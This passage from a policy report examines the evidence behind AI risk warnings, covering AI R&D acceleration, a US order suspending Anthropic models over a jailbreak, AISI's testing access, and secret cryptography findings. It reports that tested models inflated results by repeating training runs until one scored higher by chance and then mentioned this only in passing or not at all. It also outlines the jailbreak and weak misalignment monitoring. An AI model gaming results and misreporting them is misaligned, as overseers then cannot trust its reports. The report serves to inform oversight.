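times as fast. This is more than the 1.35 that instant completion of the AI-led work would allow, so AI would also have to be helping substantially with the rest.

Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted material that it said was confidential and could help other developers move faster. METR was free to give its main conclusions and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain about it too. Seeing that evidence might therefore not settle the question.

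A House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland replied on 4 December that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report (White, 2026). She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

On timing, the estimate supports AISI's first premise better than its second, because one doubling of the pace doesn't show that it will double again. AI tools may have given researchers one large boost or the first of several. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also found it plausible that July's models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, though it agreed that catastrophic risk was low.

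### Can AI do the research itself?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's direct test of full automation, in which models had to invent a better way of training AI. The researchers compared the models' work with a recent method, devised by humans, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They chose two models that had never seen the paper on that method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each model got 3,000 hours on specialised AI chips and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run experiments and decide what to try next.

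Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching the human method's gain. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that gain, but its method made training much slower. After Epoch adjusted for this and left out gains from repeated runs, the figure was 15%. Even that improvement seems to have come from methods Sol had already learned. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their scores by repeating nearly identical training runs until one scored higher by chance, although they had written in their own records that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol did not mention them. AISI could cite this behaviour in support of its third premise. The behaviour also limits how much the models can speed up research, because someone has to check everything they report.

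Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, did not match the human paper's results even though they had probably seen the paper in training. Models therefore had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one.

Epoch's and METR's findings are compatible, because METR estimated how much faster people work with AI, whereas Epoch tested AI working alone. A company can double its pace with assistants that can't complete a project by themselves. Epoch's result suggests that the summer's models were not close to recursive self-improvement, but it comes from one research problem, and a single score can't show a trend. Owen and Bye themselves stressed that progress had been exceptionally fast. If a model released next spring matched the human method without having seen it, AISI's claim that recursive self-improvement is close would be much stronger.

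Other results from autumn 2026 are similarly uneven. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that six models tried 11 tasks from Epoch's own work, and that the verdict on automating that work was "not yet". *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported OpenAI's finding that its agents could complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. The agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to running models.

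### Why change may be slower

In September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher, working under human supervision, by March 2028. Meeting this target would not amount to recursive self-improvement as Burnham described it, because people would still direct the work. OpenAI also expects overall progress to be slower than its figures for coding and experiments suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

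The tasks that people still have to do limit how much AI can speed up research. If AI does 90% of the work instantly and people take as long as before over the remaining 10%, research goes at most ten times as fast. At 99%, the limit is a hundred times. Progress could therefore seem modest for years and then speed up sharply as the last human tasks are automated, or it could stay modest because they can't be. Experiments also take time and computing power, even when AI designs them.

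*Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a small pilot study, surveyed experts and superforecasters on how likely a threefold acceleration would be if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The median expert put the probability at only 20.5%, and the median superforecaster at 18%. They thought that improvements made after a model's initial training were the most likely to speed up, and that a large acceleration in building physical computing capacity was unlikely.

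METR estimated a twofold acceleration before AI had passed any such test, which is some evidence that the forecasters were too cautious. But METR measured benchmark scores, while the forecasters were considering growth in effective computing power, which combines hardware with more efficient methods. Superforecasters had also badly underestimated AI progress in mathematics, so their scepticism deserves less weight here than it would on most subjects.

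In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave a broader argument for slower change. They distinguish between AI's abilities, the products people build with them and the use of those products. Organisations take years to change how they work, especially where mistakes are dangerous, and some knowledge comes only from practical experience. Faster progress inside an AI company would therefore affect the rest of the economy only gradually, leaving more time to correct mistakes.

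This argument is more reassuring about AI in hospitals and power stations than about AI in the companies that build it. AISI is concerned about systems that developers use internally, where there are few customers to persuade and managers want to adopt new models immediately. Slow adoption elsewhere would limit the damage from some failures, but it would not make it easier for developers to monitor a model that is helping to build its successor.

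## Evidence that is secret or held by AI developers

Only the developer has the logs and test results needed to determine whether it can still monitor a model that is helping to build its successor. Outsiders also can't see the evidence behind many official warnings, because either the government keeps it secret or a company owns it.

Governments often have good reasons for secrecy. If an agency learned of a planned attack by reading a gang's messages, publishing the details would prompt the gang to change its phones. Describing a weakness that nobody has repaired would help attackers find it. But an agency with poor evidence can give the same reasons, and the public can't tell the two situations apart.

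Evidence about a model usually belongs to its developer, which keeps the model's parameters, the records of how people used it and the results of internal tests. A minister can declassify a government secret but can't normally publish a company's. Other people who have seen the evidence may have signed confidentiality agreements. One agreement with Anthropic prohibited organisations from sharing some information about software vulnerabilities, even with trusted partners. Anthropic changed its terms after Rep. Gottheimer objected, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*.

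### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21pm on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Mythos 5 was for approved organisations, and Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards, was for the public. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic suspended everyone's access because, Free Press Journal reported, it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

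| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to selected defenders and holds it back from the public |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The government issues its order, and Anthropic disables both models for all users |
| 26 June | The government lets selected organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls |
| 1 July | Anthropic begins restoring Fable 5 worldwide |

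Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the order as an export control directive. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* quotes its justification, which refers to "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security, wording that resembles the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. American export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export, which explains why the order covered Anthropic's staff. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. The 2018 act also exempts decisions made under it from most of the ordinary law on judicial review of federal agencies. If the order relied on that act, Anthropic would have had trouble getting a court to test the evidence.

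The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a method of getting round a model's safeguards. The method essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Anthropic said the government had described the jailbreak only orally. In a demonstration that the company reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities.

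The jailbreak came from a report by Amazon researchers, according to a later Anthropic statement summarised by MLex (2026). By then Anthropic's account was slightly less reassuring. Free Press Journal reported that in one instance the model had also written code to demonstrate a vulnerability. Almost everything the public knows about the technical evidence comes from Anthropic, the target of the order.

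More than a hundred executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Many of the signatories' companies were losing a tool they used. Google competes with Anthropic and has also invested in it, so it had interests on both sides.

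The British think tank RUSI warned that the order might be the first of many to treat AI development as a security matter. The order, as RUSI quotes it, makes no exception for close allies. It still barred British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand citizens from both models on 22 June, when the Five Eyes agencies told company boards to act quickly.

Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product that hundreds of millions of people could use. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. It also said that no developer could promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. No system had withstood AISI's safeguard tests by December 2025, which supports Anthropic's claim about jailbreak resistance.

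The government ended the controls after 18 days, once Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique in the Amazon report. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the time ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 first, and Anthropic agreed to coordinate with the government before giving it to more domestic and foreign partners.

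### Did the evidence match the cost?

The answer depends mostly on how much Fable 5 added to what attackers could already do. Anthropic said it had confirmed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. If so, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could switch to another model. Under the break-even rule, a measure that attackers can evade nine times out of ten is justified only if the probability of harm is ten times as high as it would need to be for a measure they could not evade.

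Nationality was also a poor guide to danger. As written, the order would have barred a Canadian hospital's security team but not an American criminal.

The government may have had much better evidence than it showed. On 11 June, the day before the order, Senator Mark Warner recounted a private briefing by General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA. Rudd had told him that in authorised tests Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours", according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*. If Fable 5's safeguards were restraining a similar ability, officials had reason to worry about even a small weakness in them. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) reported that Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws.

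However, a test of Mythos with the NSA's permission doesn't show that the jailbreak released the same ability in Fable 5. Anthropic said the jailbreak did not, and that thousands of hours of testing, some by the US government and AISI, had found no jailbreak that worked broadly. Warner's account also leaves out the most important details of the test, such as whether the model started inside the network and whether anyone was defending it.

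On the public evidence, the order was out of proportion to the danger. A short deadline for fixing the flaw would have disrupted users much less. Officials may have tried something like that first. Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. limits access to advanced Anthropic AI models* reports, citing unofficial sources, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem and disable the model temporarily, and that the company refused. If true, this would make the order look less hasty, but it wouldn't show that the jailbreak was dangerous.

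### The model that AISI did not test

Developers can also withhold evidence from governments, as a government withheld its reasons from a company and the public in June. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, with relaxed safeguards and only for approved partners. The Financial Times reported that the company had declined to let the UK's AISI test the model before release, although similar American organisations had access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model.

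The newspaper's sources said the decision had caused concern in Whitehall and at AISI. The government's public response was much calmer. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* quotes the Cabinet Office saying that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with companies including Anthropic. The statement neither confirms nor explains the exclusion. Neither side said whether AISI would get the model later.

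The June settlement may be one explanation. Anthropic had agreed to coordinate with the US government before giving Mythos 5 to more foreign partners, and it may have felt less free to share the next version. This is a guess, and the June terms did not keep British testers out for long, since AISI was testing Mythos 5 in July.

Commentators drew opposite lessons. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. The American lawyer Preston Byrne blamed Britain's regulation of online speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which quotes both, also points out that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only days earlier and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April, so skipping these tests could be a single decision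 rather than a policy.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. After release, AISI can buy access to most closed models like any other customer, though only with the safeguards on and too late to influence the launch. It can't buy a model that Anthropic supplies only to partners of its choosing, so voluntary access matters more in that case.

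Voluntary access can also distort what a public assessor reports. Suppose developers release 20 models in a year and 4 have some dangerous ability. If they submit all 16 harmless models but only 2 of the dangerous ones, even an institute with excellent tests will find the ability in 2 of 18 models, or 11%, when the true share is 20%. There is no evidence that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 to hide a dangerous ability. AISI could guard against this distortion by listing in each report the major models it asked for and didn't get.

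Parliament can't easily obtain the missing evidence. AISI is part of the government, so its staff give evidence to select committees on behalf of ministers and under their direction, as set out in the Osmotherly Rules, the government's guidance for civil servants who appear before committees. Ministers can therefore limit what AISI's staff say about a dispute with a company whose cooperation they want to keep. AISI also has no results to give MPs for tests it hasn't run. MPs can question the developer directly, but when a Commons committee asked Anthropic for METR's unredacted report on the pace of its research, the company refused.

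American testing is no more open. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, which groups on the left and right had asked it to release. People who haven't seen the framework can't judge whether officials applied it properly.

### The NSA and the unnamed weaknesses

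On 2 December 2026 the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director stated that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use. The agencies did not name the companies or the algorithms, and both the government and the companies withheld the evidence that month.

The officials' descriptions of the danger seemed to conflict. In the joint statement, the three agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", but in a separate notice the same day, the NSA described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026).

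Both could be true, because the NSA was writing mainly for the operators of classified and military networks, and it warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. A weakness that nobody can exploit for five years does not immediately threaten someone's online shopping, but it is a serious problem for a diplomatic cable that must stay secret for twenty years.

Secrecy also caused confusion over which discoveries the officials meant. Two days before the warning, Anthropic had published theoretical attacks on post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the warning to these attacks. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, told journalists that the secret discovery was a different one, which was new and valid and concerned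 "other algorithms" in current use. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse had learned of it from the Americans through classified channels. He said questions about who had found it were "for NSA".

The New York Times reported that the NSA had recently asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, notes that the newspaper relied on people familiar with the matter and that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed or denied the request.

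*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gave a similar account. At least three companies, including Google to a lesser extent, had told officials that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked for a pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. It was unclear whether every company agreed to the pause.

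Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that by 8 December the NSA was disputing the reports and saying it wasn't slowing AI. That statement could be true even if the agency had asked for a pause in one narrow field. The evidence for the request therefore still comes from anonymous sources, though two news organisations with good contacts reported it.

On 5 December the two developers confirmed part of the story in a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates. They did not mention a request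 to pause, but they argued against the reasoning behind such a request, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

Two companies found weaknesses separately, which matters to that argument. If they found the same one, a third laboratory, perhaps in China, could probably find it too, and a pause would mostly delay the defenders. If they found different ones, there may be many more to find. Readers can't tell from the statement which happened, so they can't work out how much time a pause might have gained.

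### What outsiders could check about the cryptography

Outsiders can learn a little from what insiders did. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA's guidance suggested 3,072-bit RSA, a strong version of a very common encryption method, as a stopgap for systems that can't yet be upgraded. The NSA would be unlikely to recommend RSA, even temporarily, if it knew the method was completely broken. But *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects comments from Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said his firm had received a briefing and told people to assume the problem affected anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the other common method. Prince may have been giving cautious advice rather than hinting at what he knew.

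The timetables are also mixed evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027, while the NCSC kept its 2030 deadline for the highest-priority systems. The companies may know more, or they may have newer systems and more to lose from a theft. Anyone can check some of their progress by connecting to their websites, because the visitor's computer and the server agree openly on an encryption method.

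Because the algorithm was secret, a bank's engineers couldn't tell which of their systems to fix first. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the lack of detail fed speculation that large parts of banking and the internet were days or weeks from being vulnerable. The joint statement should have calmed some of these fears, but it still didn't name the algorithm.

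Anthropic had handled earlier discoveries more openly. In July it published an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. It had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June and consulted academics before releasing full papers. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), outsiders could check the attack easily because it ran in a few hours against a weakened version of HAWK, so anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret key. Anthropic's other main result that month, a faster attack on the widely used AES cipher, was harder to check. A computer can verify the proof of such a result, but a human expert still has to make sure that the theorem means what people think it means.

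Nobody had deployed HAWK widely, so openness carried little risk. The companies could at least publish a digital fingerprint of each unpublished paper on the secret weaknesses, a short code that in practice matches only that exact text. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful to an attacker. Once the papers came out, readers could confirm that the companies had the same text in December 2026. An independent cryptographer with a security clearance could also check the results and state publicly whether they were correct, without naming the algorithm.

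### How much the remedies let outsiders verify

| Remedy | What an outsider can verify | What the outsider still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside the company | Their conclusions and any evidence the company lets them publish | That they saw what mattered and that redactions were narrow |
| Review by cleared legislators | That someone outside the agency heard its case | The legislators' judgement and the agency's choice of evidence |
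| Declassified summary | The exact claim, its caveats and whether later events fit it | That the summary reflects the secret version |

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access much like an employee's. The company compared them to bank examiners based inside a bank. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

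OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, says each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. A delay can do as much damage as a redaction, because a report published three months late may describe a model the company has already replaced. Anthropic, for example, went from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 in less than three months. An assessor may also have to leave out questions that fall outside the agreed scope.

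METR's October review of one part of Anthropic's risk report shows what this kind of access can achieve. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment (pursuing aims their developer didn't intend) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

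METR agreed that the risk was low, but that conclusion could soon be out of date. If safety depends on what a model can't do, each more capable model needs a new safety argument. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which makes new arguments more urgent.

In the review, examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the published examples would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. METR could correct this without publishing the withheld examples, by stating whether they had made its view more or less favorable. Every assessor who has to accept redactions could do the same while revealing almost nothing the company wants to keep secret.

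Members of the American congressional intelligence committees and of Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can see classified material. The British committee oversees GCHQ, including the NCSC. The 2013 law that gives the committee its powers predates AISI and doesn't mention it. The law also lets the prime minister remove sensitive material from the committee's reports. Legislators with access to classified material could ask questions that the public can't, such as whether the NSA checked a company's discovery itself or relied on the company's account.

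The main weakness of committees is that they usually hear a case from the people who made it. In April OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the staff of a House committee on the dangers of their own cyber models, Axios reported. Warner's account of the Mythos test had a similar limitation, because his information came from the head of the agency that ran the test. As the account spread, social media users misreported it as "NSA confirms", although the NSA had published nothing. A committee would be much more useful if it had its own technical staff, took evidence from someone who disagreed with the agency and published a short agreed finding instead of relying on members' memories of a briefing.

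Legislators also cannot review a decision they do not know about. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He likened this to a secret regulatory regime, but praised the officials' handling of the encryption findings. Publishing the number of models the government blocked or delayed each year would reveal very little sensitive information.

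A declassified summary is the easiest remedy, but its writers can make the evidence look stronger than it is. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee found that the CIA's public paper on Iraq's weapons had dropped caveats that were in the secret estimate. Someone who has read both versions, such as a cleared committee or an inspector general, could certify that the likelihoods, confidence levels and dissenting views match.

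The government could have explained the June order in half a page, without describing the jailbreak technique. It could have said what the jailbreak allowed Fable 5 to do, whether other public models could do the same, who had checked, and how likely serious harm was. Anthropic described the technique in general terms on the day of the order, so fear of revealing it was soon a weak reason for the government to say nothing.

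## How the incentives of governments and developers bear on a warning

When people can't see the evidence behind a warning, they often judge it by who gains from it. Nearly everyone who warns about frontier AI gains something. Security agencies want investment in security, ministers want support for their policies, and developers sell the systems they describe as dangerous. But some of these motives are also reasons to play down the danger, and a warning may be correct even if the person giving it benefits.

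### Threat inflation and its opposite

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". Their main case is the American government's argument for invading Iraq in 2003. They sort the explanations into four groups:

- Realists think leaders can't know an enemy's intentions, so they prepare for the worst. This looks like exaggeration only in hindsight.
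- Psychologists point out that people who have formed a belief tend to read ambiguous evidence in its favour.
- Scholars of domestic politics look at the electoral, bureaucratic and financial rewards of promoting a threat.
- Constructivists argue that a society's history and identity determine which dangers seem obvious.

Only the domestic-politics explanation is mainly about incentives. An official may overstate a danger without any selfish motive, in which case a declaration of interests won't reveal the problem.

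The definition of threat inflation is hard to apply to AI because it requires knowing what a disinterested analysis would conclude. Historians can now judge that for Iraq, but it is too early to do so for a forecast about 2028. An accusation of threat inflation therefore needs evidence, just as the warning does.

A warning can inflate a threat even if every statement in it is true. Benjamin Friedman gives an example in a chapter published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. Someone tells a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope to beware of avalanches, and cites skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but the speaker leaves out how likely an avalanche is on that slope. Friedman admits that it is hard to tell inflation from prudence "when the speaker's job is to warn", as the NCSC's is.

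Friedman's account helps to explain why dangers are played down as well as why they are exaggerated. If the response to a threat brings large benefits to a few organisations and spreads the cost thinly, those organisations will promote the threat and few people will object. A national cyber defence programme is an example, since agencies and contractors gain and each taxpayer pays a few pounds. If the response imposes large costs on a few and helps everyone else a little, government may do too little. This applies to limits on releasing new models, since a handful of developers would bear most of the cost. One would therefore expect too much alarm when the remedy is public spending and too little when it is regulation.

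Neglect can also come from ordinary budgeting. Ransomware crippled Comhairle nan Eilean Siar, the council for Scotland's Western Isles, in November 2023. According to O'Sullivan, auditors later found that the council had known of many of the weaknesses since 2021–22 and never fixed them. The repairs would have cost money immediately to prevent an attack that might never have happened.

| Who speaks | What alarm may bring | What reassurance may bring |
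|---|---|---|
| Security agency | Budget, authority, protection from blame | Credit for keeping the country safe |
| Testing institute | Budget, influence | Continued access to developers' models |
| Minister or legislator | Attention, grounds for a policy | Investment, growth |
| AI developer | Prestige, sales, rules that burden rivals | Fewer restrictions and lawsuits |
| Security company | Sales | Little |

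### Agencies

An agency that warns of an attack that never comes may suffer some embarrassment, but one that fails to warn of a real attack may face a public inquiry. Suppose a missed attack would cost the agency ten times as much as a false alarm. To protect itself, it should warn whenever

p × 10 > (1 − p) × 1

where p is the probability of the attack. This is true whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. If the agency issued many warnings at exactly that level, ten out of eleven would be false alarms, without any dishonesty. The public might even want this, if a missed attack would also hurt it ten times as much. The harm comes when the agency leaves out the 9% and readers assume that the attack is likely.

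A fear of blame doesn't always lead to exaggerated probabilities. The Canadian intelligence analysts whose forecasts Mandel and Barnes scored were less confident than their record justified.

In November 2026, the NCSC published its forecast of AI-powered attacks on infrastructure with a call for "urgent investment in resilience". Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said the country had "got away with doing tech on the cheap" for decades. According to O'Sullivan, the Chancellor had announced new money the week before, including £60 million for the first phase of a national "Cyber Shield", £70 million for a centre to find weaknesses across critical infrastructure, and funding for an AI security centre run by the NCSC. Proposed legislation would also require regulated organisations to report significant incidents to the NCSC within 24 hours.

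The NCSC therefore stands to gain money and authority from concern about AI. But the Chancellor had announced funding before the forecast was published, so the forecast can't have won that money, though the NCSC may have made the same case in private. Most of the investment Horne wanted would also go to other organisations' neglected systems rather than to his own agency.

AISI has mixed incentives. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, reports that the institute has received £360 million of government money, while its American counterpart will get about $10 million this year. Serious dangers help to justify that spending. But AISI has no regulatory power and relies on developers for early access, so it also has a reason not to embarrass them. Its November letter to the prime minister criticised current safety techniques,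 which suggests that this reliance has not stopped it from raising concerns.

### Politicians

In *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, Rosenberg (2025) found that both main American parties have long used fear to persuade voters, with China and climate change as his examples. He saw both risks and rewards in the tactic. A politician who frightens people about AI may also frighten away investors or create a demand for action that the government can't meet.

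Andy Burnham tried to satisfy both audiences in September 2026, when the Liberal Democrat leader asked him about AI in the Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*, a Press Association story, quotes him agreeing that AI threatens national security and adding that it "could be the source of solutions". He also said he had given the AI minister a seat at the Cabinet table. A government spokesperson called Britain "a world leader in AI security".

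Warning about AI doesn't have to conflict with promoting growth. The government plans to develop the Cyber Shield's AI defences with British industry, so a warning about AI attacks also supports an industrial policy. The most convenient message for a minister is that the danger is serious and that the government's existing plans will deal with it. By the end of November, Burnham had gone well beyond this message and told MPs that the world was at a tipping point. That claim is harder to explain as a bid for investment.

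Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, called for an international treaty that same September week. He said the debate ranged from warnings about the end of humanity to claims of "marketing hype" before a stock market listing, and argued that governments must step in "either way". But the two possibilities call for different responses. If the warnings are mostly marketing, governments need accurate information from companies much more than a treaty on superintelligence.

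### Developers

Calling a model powerful and too risky to release guarantees attention from security teams and investors, according to the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals. That attention is worth a great deal to Anthropic. AJ Bell reported that in September the company was preparing a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion.

A warning can also damage a competitor. Strict rules on safeguards, for example, would suit Anthropic better than Z.ai, which gives its models away and whose GLM-5.3 did badly in Anthropic staff's comparison of safeguards.

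Alarm about AI can also hurt developers. The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic's Strategic Retrenchment Amid Pentagon Crisis* (2026) reported that the Trump administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026, and that the company began tripling its policy team and opening a permanent office in Washington. In June a government order took Anthropic's two newest models offline. Developers also risk lawsuits, and a company that has called its own model dangerous would have trouble telling a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm. In April, Fortune described Illinois as a battleground between OpenAI and Anthropic over liability for AI catastrophes.

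A developer would like the public to believe that its models are extremely capable, which helps sales, and that it is unusually careful with them, because admitting that a model is unsafe invites restrictions. Its claims about capability therefore deserve more suspicion than its admissions that safeguards are weak.

### People who move between the two

Matt Clifford helped design Britain's AI strategy and advised the prime minister on AI until 2025. He had chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious research, since 2022, according to Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns*. Around the start of September 2026, he announced that he was joining Anthropic to lead its work with governments outside North America, The Stack reported. He intended to keep the ARIA post.

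On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that the arrangement created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Much of the research ARIA funds involves AI. She asked what assessment officials had made before agreeing to the arrangement, and what would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal from particular decisions.

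*UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had said Matt Clifford's roles at ARIA and Anthropic would not conflict. Clifford resigned as ARIA chair on 7 September so that the new job would not become, in his words, "a distraction" (Times Higher Education, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*, 2026). He agreed to stay until 6 November, with safeguards, at the government's request. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* reports that Onwurah still wanted to see the conflict assessments and know how the situation had arisen.

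Anthropic has other links to governments. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a senior adviser to the company in 2025. The official guidance to him, *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*, says that he last had access to government information 14 months earlier and would not advise on specific UK policy, but that it is hard to show that everything he knew is now obsolete. Anthropic also appointed to its board Chris Liddell, a deputy White House chief of staff in President Trump's first term (Anthropic, 2026). The Trump administration still took action against the company a month later.

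None of these cases shows that anyone altered a warning. ARIA funds research and doesn't write threat assessments. It also isn't obvious which way a tie to Anthropic would push an official, since someone hoping to work at the company might exaggerate the danger of AI in general but play down the danger of Claude.

Selling shares is the cleanest way to deal with a financial conflict of interest. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded AISI and now chairs it, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute. The Star reports that the company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and might soon be worth $900 billion, so he may have given up a very large gain. Having sold, he has no direct financial reason to favour the company.

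### Was the Mythos announcement disclosure or marketing?

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it limited access to about 50 organisations through a defensive scheme called Project Glasswing. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described the result as an "industrywide panic". Anthropic reported that Mythos had found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years, and had produced 181 working attacks on the Firefox browser, compared with two from the company's previous flagship model.

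In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie called the restricted release of Mythos responsible but complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Anthropic had not said how often the model raised false alarms. If a model raises thousands, skilled people have to sort through its output, which makes it much less useful to an amateur attacker. Schneier and Lie also noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller public models.

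By June, the verdict in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier, 2026) was harsher. Schneier called the project "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Daniel Stenberg is the lead developer of curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. After someone ran Mythos on curl's code, he wrote that the hype had been "primarily marketing" (Stenberg, 2026).

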